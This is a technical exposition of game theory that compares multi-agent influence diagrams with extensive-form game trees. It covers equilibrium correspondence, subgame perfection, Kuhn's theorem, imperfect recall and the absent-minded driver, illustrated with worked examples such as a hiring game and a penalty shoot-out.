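- The tree's death over the winter depends on its sickness and on the doctor's visit.

The arrow from the poisoning to the patio represents Alice's memory of what she did. Koller and Milch's solution depends on that arrow, because they find the best rule for the patio before the rule for the poisoning. If Alice forgot whether she had poisoned the tree, she would have to judge its health partly from how likely she was to have poisoned it, so she would need the poisoning rule first.

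The four variables in the smallest splitting set form a chain, with arrows from poisoning to sickness, from sickness to the doctor and from the doctor to the patio. Only one order is possible, so there is only one tree with this splitting set. It has one node for the poisoning, two chance nodes for the sickness, four nodes for Bob and eight for the patio. The 13 decision nodes fall into seven information sets:

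| Decision | What the player knows | Nodes in the information set |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: poison the tree? | nothing | the root |
| Bob: call a doctor? | sick | poison, sick; no poison, sick |
| Bob: call a doctor? | healthy | poison, healthy; no poison, healthy |
| Alice: build the patio? | poison, doctor | poison, sick, doctor; poison, healthy, doctor |
| Alice: build the patio? | poison, no doctor | poison, sick, no doctor; poison, healthy, no doctor |
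| Alice: build the patio? | no poison, doctor | no poison, sick, doctor; no poison, healthy, doctor |
| Alice: build the patio? | no poison, no doctor | no poison, sick, no doctor; no poison, healthy, no doctor |

Bob and Alice each know something the other doesn't. Bob knows whether the tree is sick but not whether it was poisoned, so his information sets join nodes from the two halves of the game tree. Alice knows whether there was poison but not whether the tree is sick, so each of her information sets for the patio decision stays within one half and joins a node where the tree is sick to one where it is healthy.

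Information sets record what players observe, which may be less than what they can infer. Suppose Bob's strategy is to call a doctor exactly when the tree is sick. Alice, who knows his strategy in equilibrium, can infer from the doctor's visit that the tree is sick. The node "poison, healthy, doctor" still belongs to her information set because play could reach it if Bob used another strategy, and the modeler has to draw the game tree before anyone has chosen a strategy.

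Inference from chance events is different, because their probabilities are part of the game. If poison always made the tree sick and nothing else did, the branches "poison, healthy" and "no poison, sick" would have probability 0. Once the modeler deleted them, each of Bob's information sets would contain a single node. He would then know whether Alice had poisoned the tree, even though the network has no arrow from the poisoning to his decision.

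Information sets also don't show whether a player's ignorance matters. Suppose Bob values a living tree at 10, a doctor costs 3, and a sick tree survives with probability 0.8 if the doctor comes and 0.4 otherwise. Calling the doctor then gives Bob an expected payoff of 0.8 · 10 − 3 = 5, and not calling gives him 0.4 · 10 = 4. These payoffs are the same at both nodes of his "sick" set, because a sick tree's chance of survival doesn't depend on what made it sick, so Bob can decide without guessing what Alice did. Koller and Milch use the phrase "perfect enough" for the information in a small abstract game with the same feature.

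The firm in the hiring game has a harder decision because it would rather hire at one node of each set and reject at the other. It has to estimate which node it is at, and that estimate depends on the worker's strategy. Alice has the same difficulty with the patio. A doctor's visit is strong evidence of sickness if Bob calls only for sick trees, but no evidence if he always calls. An information set lists the nodes where a player might be, but the probabilities of those nodes depend on the players' strategies as well as on chance.

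### The regular shape of converted trees

The tree branches on the same variables in the same order along every path, so each variable has its own level. If D is the k-th variable in the order, all of D's nodes lie k − 1 branches below the root. Deleting impossible branches doesn't change these depths, as long as the modeler keeps chance nodes that have only one branch left. All the nodes in an information set belong to one decision, so they are at the same depth.

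Every path also contains exactly one node for each variable that the tree branches on, so no path can pass through the same information set twice. This rules out absent-mindedness, in which a player returns to an information set without noticing.

Trees that people draw directly don't have to be so regular. Suppose a coin toss decides who puts down the first penny in matching pennies, and neither player learns the result or sees the other's penny. A tree that shows the moves in the order they happen starts with the toss. The player Even has one node directly below the toss, reached if Even goes first, and two nodes one level further down, reached if Odd goes first and chooses heads or tails. All three nodes belong to one information set, which spans two depths.

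A network for this game can omit the toss, because nobody observes it and no payoff depends on it. Converting that network gives the ordinary matching-pennies tree, which has seven nodes instead of 15. The toss could not be omitted if whoever went second could see the first penny. Who observes whom would then depend on the toss, and a network with one decision variable per player would need an arrow in each direction between the two decisions, which makes a cycle. Koller and Milch leave such games, where the available information depends on earlier events, for later extensions of the network.

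## What the conversion provably preserves, and what it loses

One network can have many trees, which differ in the order of moves and the sizes of their information sets. Solving a tree is useful only if its solutions are also solutions of the network. Koller and Milch give the basic guarantee in a lemma, which they state as a consequence of the construction. For every strategy profile (one strategy for each player), each player's expected payoff is the same in the network and in the tree.

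### Why the payoffs agree

Take a path through the tree with the values s₁, …, sₖ. Its probability is the product of the probabilities on its branches. In the network, the players' rules produce a Bayesian network, in which the probability of the same values is

Pr(s₁, …, sₖ) = Pr(s₁) · Pr(s₂ | s₁) · … · Pr(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

The two products agree factor by factor. If a factor belongs to a chance variable, it is the conditional probability that the modeler wrote on the branch. If it belongs to a decision, the earlier values include all the decision's parents and none of its descendants, so the factor is the entry in the player's decision rule for that context, which is also the number on the tree's branch. If some factor is 0, both products are 0, and the undefined probabilities further down don't affect the result.

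Play therefore reaches each leaf with the probability that the network gives to the leaf's label n. The leaf carries the expected payoff given that label, and averaging over the leaves gives the overall expected payoff:

EUᵢ = Σₙ Pr(n) · E[Uᵢ | n]

The proof assumes that the probabilities on the chance branches are correct, so it doesn't cover trees built with the shortcut that failed in the betting example.

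### Matching strategies and Nash equilibria

To carry equilibria between the network and the tree, we also need to know which strategies correspond. Hammond and colleagues (2023) call a network and a tree equivalent if each player's strategies in the tree match one to one with groups of that player's strategies in the network, and matching profiles give every player the same expected payoff. Two network strategies belong to the same group if they differ only in contexts that no strategy profile could produce, so the difference can't affect anyone's payoff. An example of such a context is a baseball runner who stays on base and is also out stealing.

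The 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues matches whole strategy profiles instead of each player's strategies separately. Read literally, this allows matches between games with different equilibria. Suppose Ann gets 1 or 0 and Bob always gets 0. Ann chooses her payoff in the network, but Bob chooses it in the tree. Matching Ann's choice of 1 with Bob's choice of 1, and likewise for 0, preserves every payoff. But Ann would always choose 1, while Bob is indifferent, so choosing 0 is an equilibrium only in the tree. The 2023 definition excludes this match because Bob has a choice in only one of the games. The conversion never moves a decision from one player to another, so it doesn't create such cases.

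With the stricter definition, every Nash equilibrium in the tree corresponds to one in the network, and vice versa. Suppose a profile is an equilibrium in the tree, but some player could gain by switching strategies in the matching network profile. The new strategy also has a match in the tree, and the other players' strategies stay the same. Since matching profiles give the same payoffs, the player could also gain in the tree, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works from the network to the tree.

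In the hiring game's profile where every worker studies and the firm hires only graduates, every worker gets a job, so the network's payoff formulas reduce to 3 + T for the worker and 5T − 2 for the firm. T is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the expected payoffs are 3.5 and 0.5. In the tree, play reaches the leaves (4, 3) and (3, −2) with probability 1/2 each, and their average is also (3.5, 0.5).

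The possible deviations have the same payoffs in both forms too:

| Worker's plan, if the firm hires only graduates | Worker gets | Firm's plan, if every worker studies | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| always study | 3.5 | hire only graduates | 0.5 |
| study only if hard-working | 2 | hire everyone | 0.5 |
| study only if lazy | 1.5 | hire nobody | −0.5 |
| never study | 0 | hire only non-graduates | −0.5 |

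Neither player can gain by switching, and randomizing only averages these payoffs, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium in both the network and the tree. The firm's rule for non-graduates is never used under this profile, but the tree still needs a corresponding rule because other profiles produce non-graduates.

### Equilibria that survive small mistakes

Suppose players must choose every option with at least some small positive probability. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of such games as those minimum probabilities shrink to zero. This definition rules out strategies that are good only if nobody makes a mistake.

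In the warehouse game, robot two patrols after a quick move and stays put after a slow one, so robot one gets 2 at either speed. Hammond and colleagues calculate that if robot two makes the wrong choice with probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one, robot one expects 2 + 2ε from moving quickly and 2 − ε′ from moving slowly. Robot one should therefore move quickly however small these probabilities are, so the equilibrium in which it moves slowly isn't trembling-hand perfect.

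To prove that these equilibria also carry over both ways, Hammond and colleagues give each option in an information set the same minimum probability as in the matching decision context. The two forms of the game with mistakes are then equivalent, so their Nash equilibria match, and so do the limits of those equilibria as the minimum probabilities shrink.

### Subgames in the two forms

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which rules out threats a player would not carry out. In a tree, a subgame is a node with everything below it, provided no information set lies partly inside and partly outside. The whole game is also a subgame, and smaller ones are called proper.

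A network has no part "below" a node as a tree does, so Hammond and colleagues (2021) build on Koller and Milch and define its subgames by relevance. A variable is relevant to a decision if changing its probability table, payoff table or decision rule could change the best option there, even though the player knows the values of the decision's parents. The arrows alone determine whether this is possible for some choice of numbers. A subgame must contain everything relevant to each of its decisions, and every variable on a chain of arrows between two of its members. The variables outside take fixed values, and each combination gives a separate subgame.

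The hiring game has no proper subgame in either form. The firm needs to know the worker's rule to judge what a degree reveals about temperament, and the worker needs to know the firm's rule to judge what a degree is worth.

Hammond and colleagues (2023) then change the job vacancy so that only the worker's degree matters to the firm. They don't specify the exact payoff, so suppose the firm gets 1 if D2 = D1, that is, if it hires a graduate or rejects a non-graduate, and 0 otherwise. The worker's payoffs stay the same. In the network, an arrow from the degree to the firm's payoff replaces the arrow from temperament.

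The profile in which no worker studies and the firm hires nobody, with or without a degree, is a Nash equilibrium in both forms. The worker gets 0 and would get −1 or −2 by studying. The firm gets 1, the most it can get.

The Nash equilibrium is also subgame perfect in the tree. The firm still can't see temperament, so its information set for graduates contains nodes from both the "hard-working" and "lazy" halves of the tree. No smaller part of the tree therefore qualifies as a subgame, so any Nash equilibrium of the whole game is subgame perfect.

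In the network, the firm's decision and its payoff form a subgame. If the worker has a degree, hiring gives the firm 1 and rejecting gives it 0, whatever the worker's temperament or strategy. Rejecting graduates is therefore not optimal in that subgame, so the equilibrium that relies on it is not subgame perfect. In the network's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every worker studies and the firm hires every graduate and no one else, with payoffs (3.5, 1). The equilibrium with rejection gives the worker 3.5 less, because the worker believes a threat that the firm has no reason to carry out.

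Trembling-hand perfection rules out the threat even in the tree. If workers sometimes study by mistake, play sometimes reaches the firm's information set for graduates, and the firm does better there by hiring. The tree still has the payoffs needed to reject the threat, but its definition of a subgame is too coarse for subgame perfection to reject it.

Hammond and colleagues (2021) give a network with four proper subgames that converts to a tree with none. One of the network's subgames lets us solve the first player's decision without knowing how the second player will act. A tree can't have such a subgame, because a tree's subgames always run to the end of play.

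### Why subgame perfection carries over in one direction

According to Hammond and colleagues, every subgame of the tree corresponds to a subgame of the network, with the same payoffs except for a constant that affects no decision. A profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame of the network is therefore also one in every subgame of the tree, so subgame perfection carries over from the network to the tree. The modified hiring game is a counterexample to the converse.

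The proof starts from the fact that each information set in the tree lies either entirely inside a subgame or entirely outside it. The next step is that each player in the subgame observes everything that happened before it began, so the network must have arrows from those earlier variables to the player's decision. Once the player knows the values of those variables, the rules and probabilities that produced them no longer matter.

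That inference can fail if the modeler deletes branches with probability 0. Suppose an entrant decides whether to enter a market. The incumbent sees a perfectly reliable report of the entrant's choice and decides whether to start a price war. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, both get 1 without a price war and −1 with one. The network has arrows from entry to the report, from the report to the incumbent's decision, and from both decisions to both payoffs. It has no arrow from entry to the incumbent's decision.

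Suppose the incumbent threatens a price war after a report of entry, and the entrant stays out. In the network, each decision is relevant to the other, because the relevance test uses only the arrows and ignores the fact that the report is always accurate. The network therefore has no proper subgame, and subgame perfection doesn't rule out the threat. In the tree, deleting the false reports leaves the incumbent with a single node after entry, which starts a proper subgame. There the incumbent gets 1 from peace and −1 from a price war, so subgame perfection rules out the threat.

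This profile is subgame perfect in the network but not in the tree, so the theorem needs an extra condition. Keeping the impossible branches, as Koller and Milch do, is enough here, and so is drawing the redundant arrow from entry to the incumbent's decision.

### What the proofs cover

The proofs cover finite games, with finitely many variables and finitely many values for each. They show only that equilibria match, not that one exists. Whether a game has an equilibrium in behavior strategies can depend on what the players remember.

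The proof for Nash equilibria also works for other concepts that depend only on players' strategies and payoffs. For example, if one strategy in the tree is never better than another and sometimes worse, the same is true of the corresponding strategies in the network.

Hammond and colleagues leave two refinements, sequential equilibrium and perfect Bayesian equilibrium, to future work. Both involve a player's beliefs about which node of an information set play has reached, and those nodes can differ between trees of the same network. For example, robot two's information set after a quick move has one or two nodes, depending on where the modeler puts breakage in the tree. Defining these refinements for a network would require expressing the beliefs in terms of variables.

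### What the tree no longer records

A game tree doesn't record which nodes stand for the same variable. Hammond and colleagues (2021) use two coin flips as an example. The tree has one node for the first flip and two for the second, although the second flip is a single event. The same tree would also fit a case where Ann flips a dime after heads and Bob flips a quarter after tails, so the two lower nodes stand for different events.

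Independence also becomes harder to see. In a network of two coin flips, the missing arrow shows that neither flip affects the other, whatever their probabilities. In the tree, a reader has to compare the probabilities at the two nodes for the second flip, and can't tell whether they are equal because the network has no arrow or just by coincidence.

In the original hiring game, the network shows that a job offer gives no further evidence about temperament once one knows whether the applicant has a degree. The leaf probabilities in the tree confirm this for the equilibrium in which both sides randomize. Among non-graduates with an offer, the share of hard workers is (1/5) / (1/5 + 2/5) = 1/3. Among those without an offer, it is also (1/20) / (1/20 + 1/10) = 1/3.

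### Converting a tree back into a network

Hammond and colleagues also give a procedure for the opposite direction, which they call efg2maid. In outline, the modeler does the following:

1. Treat the tree as a graph, and draw an arrow to each node from every node above it.
2. Merge each information set into one decision, and remove the arrows from variables whose values the player can't tell there.
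3. Merge the nodes and decisions that stand for the same variable.
4. Turn the leaves into utility variables for each player.
5. Fill in the tables from the tree. If a combination of values matches no path, give chance variables a placeholder value and utility variables the value 0.

Step 3 requires knowledge from outside the tree, which the modeler supplies by grouping chance nodes, or one player's information sets, into intervention sets, each representing one real-world variable. The members of a set must have the same number of branches, and no path may pass through the set twice. The 2023 definition also requires that every path to a member first pass through the same intervention sets.

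This last condition determines part of the grouping in the hiring game. The firm's information set for graduates has one node below each of the worker's two nodes, so the worker's nodes must belong to the same intervention set. But the tree doesn't determine whether the firm's information sets for graduates and non-graduates represent one decision or two. Someone who knows that one hiring system handles both kinds of applicant would merge them.

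When no such knowledge is available, Hammond and colleagues suggest making each intervention set a singleton, which gives an equivalent but possibly larger network. However, their condition on paths doesn't always allow singleton sets, as the hiring game shows.

Given the intervention sets, the procedure can produce only one network, but it isn't always the original one. Converting the hiring game to a tree and back, with the right intervention sets, gives eight arrows instead of seven. The new arrow runs from the worker's degree to the firm's payoff. Step 1 draws it because the degree comes earlier in the tree, and no later step checks whether the firm's payoff varies with the degree.

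An extra arrow like this can change the solutions. In the modified hiring game, the round trip adds an arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff. The firm's payoff still doesn't vary with temperament, but the relevance test uses only the arrows, so the firm's decision no longer forms a subgame of its own. The equilibrium in which nobody studies and the firm hires nobody becomes subgame perfect again. The original and returned networks are equivalent to the same tree and have the same Nash equilibria, but their subgame-perfect equilibria differ.

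A reduced tree loses more. The four-leaf tree for the warehouse robots has no breakage variable, so converting it back can't restore one. Its payoffs would also fit a warehouse where nothing breaks and robot two dislikes leaving a quick robot unwatched, so the tree can't show how the equilibria would change if the goods were sturdier.

### What would have happened otherwise

A question about sturdier goods is about an intervention, a change someone makes from outside the game. A modeler can answer such questions with a network if its arrows represent causes, which the basic definition doesn't guarantee. A modeler can also answer some of them with a tree. Hammond and colleagues consider a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random. To represent it in the tree, the modeler assigns probability 1/2 to each branch at both of the worker's nodes, which requires knowing that the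 two nodes are the same decision. If the firm knows about the lottery, it doesn't treat a degree as evidence of temperament, and it hires everyone. The worker's expected payoff is then 5 − 1/2 · 3/2 = 17/4.

Other interventions are possible only in some of a game's trees. In matching pennies, suppose a referee makes Even copy Odd's penny. In the network, this adds an arrow from Odd's decision to Even's. If Odd moves first in the tree, the modeler can set Even's choice separately at the nodes after heads and after tails. If Even moves first, the modeler can't make this intervention, because Even's only node is the root and Odd hasn't chosen yet.

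Counterfactual questions combine an observation of what happened with a hypothetical change. Hammond and colleagues describe a method for answering them with a tree. The method keeps the information from the observation about events above the change and restores the original probabilities below it.

The two trees for matching pennies, one with Odd first and one with Even first, have the same probabilities and payoffs for every strategy profile, but they can lead to different answers about what a player would have received from a different move. Suppose both players choose heads with probability 1/2, Odd's penny turns out to be heads, and we want to know what Even would have received by choosing tails. The method keeps moves above the change and redraws those below it. If Odd is first, Odd's penny stays heads, so Even would have received −1. If Even is first, the method redraws Odd's penny,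 so Even's expected payoff is 1/2 · (−1) + 1/2 · 1 = 0.

Hammond and colleagues remove the dependence on order by moving all the randomness into separate chance nodes at the top of the tree. Those chance events and what each player observes then determine that player's choice. Odd's penny stays heads in both trees, and the answer is −1 in both. An ordinary network needs similar additions before the modeler can use it to answer counterfactual questions. In both forms, the modeler must assume something about how the players randomize, because a decision rule gives only the probability of each choice, and infinitely many mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

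## What changes when a player forgets

Decision rules correspond to behavior strategies. A player with perfect recall can do as well with behavior strategies as with mixed ones, but some games with forgetful players have an equilibrium in mixed strategies and none in behavior strategies.

### Perfect recall in the tree and in the network

In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define perfect recall using the player's history at each node, which consists of the information sets the player visited on the way there and the move they made at each. The player has perfect recall if, within each of their information sets, every node has the same history. If two nodes in a set had different histories, the player would have known the difference earlier and then forgotten it.

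In a network, perfect recall is a matter of arrows. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, follow Koller and Milch and require an order D₁, …, Dₘ of the player's decisions such that, for every j < k,

{Dⱼ} ∪ Pa(Dⱼ) ⊆ Pa(Dₖ)

where Pa(D) is the set of parents of D. Each decision therefore has arrows from all the player's earlier decisions and from everything the player saw when making them.

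Alice has perfect recall in the Tree Killer game because an arrow runs from her poisoning decision to her patio decision, and she saw nothing before the poisoning decision that she would need to remember. In the game tree, both nodes in her information set "poison, doctor" follow her choice of poison. Without the arrow, this set would merge with "no poison, doctor", and the merged set would contain nodes that follow different choices by Alice.

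The two definitions can disagree if the modeler deletes impossible branches. Suppose Alice forgot about the poison but always found an accurate receipt in her pocket before deciding about the patio. The network would still have no arrow from the poisoning to the patio, so it would fail the test. In the tree without the impossible branches, each of her information sets would contain only nodes with the same history, so the tree would satisfy its definition.

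Perfect recall is also much weaker than perfect information, which requires every player to know all players' earlier decisions and observations. Alice doesn't have perfect information, because Bob sees whether the tree is sick and she doesn't. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) gives an example where a player's highest expected payoff is 2/3 if the player forgets, 3/2 with perfect recall and 2 with perfect information. The increase from 3/2 to 2 comes from seeing a chance event that the player never saw in the original game, so it doesn't depend on memory.

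### Kuhn's theorem

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behavior strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. For every mixed strategy, there is a behavior strategy that gives each leaf the same probability, whatever the other players do.

The proof constructs the behavior strategy. A mixed strategy gives each complete plan a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For an information set I, let W(I) be the total weight of the plans that make all the player's earlier moves on the way to I. Let W(I, a) be the total weight of those among them that also choose option a at I. The behavior strategy then chooses a with probability

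π(a | I) = W(I, a) / W(I)

If W(I) = 0, the player never reaches I and can do anything there.

Suppose a path takes the player through I₁, where they choose a₁, and then through I₂, where they choose a₂. Every plan reaches I₁ if the other players and chance allow it, so W(I₁) = 1. The plans that reach I₂ are exactly those that choose a₁ at I₁, so W(I₂) = W(I₁, a₁). Multiplying the two probabilities gives

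π(a₁ | I₁) · π(a₂ | I₂) = W(I₁, a₁) · W(I₂, a₂) / W(I₁, a₁) = W(I₂, a₂)

This is the weight of the plans that make both moves, as under the mixed strategy. On longer paths, the intermediate weights cancel in the same way.

For example, suppose Alice gives weight 1/2 to "poison the tree and build the patio", 1/4 to "poison the tree and don't build", and 1/4 to "do neither", and ignores the doctor in all three plans. Her behavior strategy is to poison the tree with probability 3/4. She then builds with probability (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3 if she has poisoned it, and never builds if she hasn't. She therefore poisons and builds with probability 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2, the same as the weight on the first plan.

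The proof relies on perfect recall when it assigns a single weight W(I) to a whole information set. Without perfect recall, different plans can lead to different nodes of the same set. If Alice forgot whether she had poisoned the tree, she would have to build with probability 2/3 at some nodes and 0 at others, but a behavior strategy allows only one probability per information set.

Turning a behavior strategy into a mixed one is easier than the reverse. The player randomly draws an action for every information set in advance, and these actions form a plan. This works for forgetful players too, provided no path visits the same information set twice.

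Hammond and colleagues (2023) carry out the proof directly in the network, with decision contexts in place of information sets, and use it to show that every network with perfect recall has an equilibrium in behavior strategies. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and each player can replace their mixed strategy with an equivalent behavior strategy. No player can then gain by deviating, because an equivalent deviation would have been profitable in the mixed equilibrium.

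Kuhn's theorem also has versions for infinite games and for other descriptions of a game. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves it for games described without a tree, and *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends it to games whose players may be unaware of some possibilities.

### A coin that the player forgets

Hammond and colleagues use a game with one player, a fair coin X and two decisions, A and B, to show what goes wrong without perfect recall. The player sees the coin and chooses a or not a at A. The player then chooses b or not b at B, remembering only the choice made at A. The network has arrows from X to A and from A to B, but none from X to B.

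Consider a mixed strategy that gives weight 1/2 to each of two plans:

- Choose a if the coin shows heads and not a if it shows tails. Then choose b after a and not b after not a.
- Always choose a, and never choose b.

Four outcomes have positive probability:

| Coin | A | B | Plan that leads there | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | a | b | copying | 1/4 |
| heads | a | not b | always a, never b | 1/4 |
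| tails | a | not b | always a, never b | 1/4 |
| tails | not a | not b | copying | 1/4 |

Suppose a behavior strategy gave the same probabilities. Let p be the probability of a after heads, q the probability of a after tails, and r the probability of b after a. The first two rows require

1/2 · p · r = 1/4 and 1/2 · p · (1 − r) = 1/4

Adding these equations gives p = 1, and so r = 1/2. The outcome "tails, a, b" has probability 0, so 1/2 · q · r = 0 and therefore q = 0. But the third row requires 1/2 · q · (1 − r) = 1/4, which is impossible if q = 0.

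Kuhn's formula gives b probability 1/2 after heads, because both plans prescribe a there and half their combined weight is on the plan that then prescribes b. It gives b probability 0 after tails, because only the second plan prescribes a there, and that plan never prescribes b afterwards. The player can't use both probabilities, because they can't tell the two cases apart when deciding whether to choose b.

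Adding an arrow from X to B solves the problem. The player chooses a with probability 1 after heads and 1/2 after tails. At the second decision, the player chooses b with probability 1/2 after "heads, a" and never chooses it after tails. The context "heads, not a" never arises, so any rule works there. Each row of the table then has probability 1/4 again.

Whether the player's forgetfulness matters depends on the payoffs. If the payoffs depend only on A and B, the player can do just as well without the extra arrow by choosing a with probability 1 after heads and 1/2 after tails, then b with probability 1/3 after a and 0 after not a. The combination "a, b" then has probability 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/4, "a, not b" has probability 1/2, and "not a, not b" has probability 1/4. These are the same probabilities as under the mixed strategy, although the relationship with the coin is different.

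### A game with no equilibrium in behavior strategies

Forgetting can do more damage when there is an opponent. Hammond and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Philipp Wichardt. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Wichardt's example as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. The goalkeeper dives left or right without seeing either choice.

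Suppose the shooter gets −2 if her choices disagree, as in Hammond and colleagues' version. If they agree, she gets 1 for a goal and −1 if the goalkeeper dives to the same side. The goalkeeper gets the negative of the shooter's payoff.

In an equilibrium, the goalkeeper can't always dive the same way. The shooter would choose the other side twice, and the goalkeeper would then want to switch. The goalkeeper must therefore randomize, which is optimal only if shots to the left and right are equally likely. If the shooter chooses left with probability p the first time and q the second time, this means

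pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), and therefore p + q = 1

Her choices then agree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Her goals and saves cancel out on average, so her expected payoff is at most −2 · 1/2 = −1. But she could get at least 0 by twice choosing the side to which the goalkeeper dives less often. She would therefore deviate, so the game has no equilibrium in behavior strategies.

The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The shooter tosses a coin before play to choose between shooting left twice and right twice, and the goalkeeper dives each way with probability 1/2. A behavior strategy can't reproduce this coin toss. Let p and q be the probabilities that she shoots left on the first and second shots. To avoid "left, right", she needs p(1 − q) = 0, so p = 0 or q = 1. If p = 0 she never shoots left twice, and if q = 1 she never shoots right twice. The textbook *Game Theory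 (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) illustrates the same point with a similar one-player example.

Fox and colleagues relate the missing equilibrium to the fixed-point theorem behind Nash's proof. The theorem requires any average of two best responses to also be a best response. If the goalkeeper dives each way with probability 1/2, "left twice" and "right twice" are both best responses for the shooter. Averaging them as behavior strategies gives p = q = 1/2, which is not a best response because she then chooses different directions half the time.

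An observation can sometimes replace a memory. In an example from *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008), a movie star wants to avoid a robot that is trying to eat at the same restaurant. A week later the star chooses again and would like to return to the same restaurant, but has forgotten which it was. The star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot doesn't. By choosing the sponsor both times, the star can return to the same restaurant and remain unpredictable to the robot.

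A mixed strategy needs a similar connection between decisions. Fox and colleagues represent it in a network by adding a variable for the randomly chosen plan, with arrows to all the player's decisions. This can create dependencies that the original arrows don't show. Hammond and colleagues extend the example above with a player who tries to guess the forgetful player's second choice from a signal about the first. Another player determines whether the signal is accurate or reversed, and the guesser can't see which. In the original network, the guess belongs to a subgame that excludes this other player's decision. But once the forgetful player's choices are correlated, the guesser should follow the signal in one case and do the opposite in the other. No single rule is optimal in both cases, so the network has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

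### Sufficient recall

A game can still be guaranteed to have an equilibrium when a player forgets things. Milch and Koller define a condition weaker than perfect recall, called sufficient recall, that is enough for this guarantee. It uses the same relevance test that determines a network's subgames. For each player, the modeler draws a graph of that player's decisions, with an arrow from one decision to another if the rule for the first is relevant to the second. The network has sufficient recall if none of these graphs contains a cycle.

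The penalty shoot-out fails this test because the best first choice depends on the rule for the second, and vice versa. The coin game passes if the payoff depends only on A and B. The player knows A when choosing B, so the rule that produced A doesn't matter. The player can find the best B for each value of A, then choose A with those responses in mind. If the payoff also depended on the coin, the value of A would be a clue to the forgotten result, and its meaning would depend on the first rule, so the test would find a cycle.

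Every network with sufficient recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavior strategies. Hammond and colleagues show that it also has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, under the definition of a subgame for networks. The proof solves the decisions in groups, starting with a group that doesn't depend on the others. Each group contains at most one decision per player, so no player has to coordinate two unsolved decisions.

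Perfect recall implies sufficient recall, but sufficient recall doesn't imply Kuhn's equivalence. The player in the coin game has sufficient recall but can't reproduce every mixed strategy with a behavior strategy. Sufficient recall also isn't necessary for an equilibrium in behavior strategies. In a one-player game, even a forgetful player always has an optimal behavior strategy, because the expected payoff is a continuous function of finitely many probabilities between 0 and 1.

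A modeler can test for sufficient recall in polynomial time. Fox and colleagues also define sufficient information, which requires the graph of relevance between all players' decisions combined to have no cycle. This condition guarantees an equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

### What it costs to add memory

A modeler can give a player perfect recall by adding the missing arrows to each decision from the player's earlier decisions and their parents. This doesn't enlarge the tree, because the splitting set already contains every decision and every parent of a decision. The new arrows may rule out some orders of the variables, but every order they allow was possible before. The information sets change, but the branches and payoffs stay the same.

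Berker and colleagues perform the same operation on the tree by dividing each of a player's information sets into groups of nodes with the same history. This is the smallest change that gives the player perfect recall, because it restores only what the player once knew.

However, the number of information sets can grow quickly. Remembering n additional binary variables multiplies the number of contexts for a decision by 2ⁿ. In the coin game, the second decision goes from two contexts to four, while the tree still has 15 nodes.

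Suppose a player goes through ten rounds and in each round sees a new two-way signal before making a two-way choice. Without memory, each decision has two contexts, so the player's rules cover 20 contexts in total. With perfect recall, the decision in round k has 2k − 1 parents: k signals and k − 1 earlier choices. The total is then

2¹ + 2³ + … + 2¹⁹ = 699,050

The tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves in both cases. The memory arrows therefore add no nodes to the tree, but they make the network much less compact. If some remembered variables are useless for the decision, the modeler can leave out their arrows.

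### The absent-minded driver

The shooter forgets what she chose, but still knows whether she is making her first or second choice. An absent-minded player doesn't know whether she has already made the same choice before. The standard example, by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, is a driver on a highway with two identical exits who can't remember at an exit whether there was an earlier one. In Fox and colleagues' version, the driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither.

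The tree has two decision nodes on one path, and both belong to the same information set. There are only two deterministic plans: "exit", which gives 0, and "continue", which gives 1. A mixed strategy averages these, so it can't give more than 1. A behavior strategy that exits with probability e, with a fresh random draw each time, gives

4 · (1 − e) · e + 1 · (1 − e)² = 1 + 2e − 3e²

The driver's expected payoff is largest at e = 1/3, where it is 4/3. This behavior strategy does better than every mixed strategy. That can't happen without absent-mindedness, because a player who is forgetful but not absent-minded always has a deterministic plan that does at least as well as any behavior strategy against the same opponents.

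The standard conversion never produces such a player, because no path passes through the same decision twice. Fox and colleagues represent the driver in a network with two decisions that share a decision rule. The driver chooses one probability of exiting and draws from it independently at each decision. The two decisions must offer the same options, and their parents must have the same possible values. If the modeler converts this network to a tree, they must then merge the information sets of the two decisions.

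The ordinary arrows in a graphical game don't show whether two decisions share a rule. Fox and colleagues give two versions of matching pennies in which Bob makes two decisions. In one he forgets what he chose, and in the other he forgets whether he has chosen. The networks look identical until each decision rule gets its own node. Neither game has an equilibrium in behavior strategies.

Extra chance variables can also represent the driver without a shared rule. The driver makes a single decision, the choice of a probability e, and two chance variables determine whether the car leaves at each exit, each with probability e. If e can be 0, 1/3 or 1, the standard conversion gives an ordinary tree with perfect recall. It has one decision node and three leaves, with payoffs 1, 4/3 and 0. The tree reproduces the original problem exactly only if the available values include the one the driver wants,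 and allowing every value between 0 and 1 would require infinitely many branches.

### How hard forgetful games are to solve

Fox and colleagues study the complexity of three questions about behavior strategies in networks. They measure a network's size by its number of variables and assume that each variable has few enough parents to keep the tables small.

| Question | Complexity in general | Complexity in a special case |
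|---|---|---|
| Can a player get more than a given payoff against fixed opponents? | NPᴾᴾ-complete | NP-complete with bounded treewidth |
| Is a given strategy profile an equilibrium? | coNPᴾᴾ-complete | coNP-complete with bounded treewidth |
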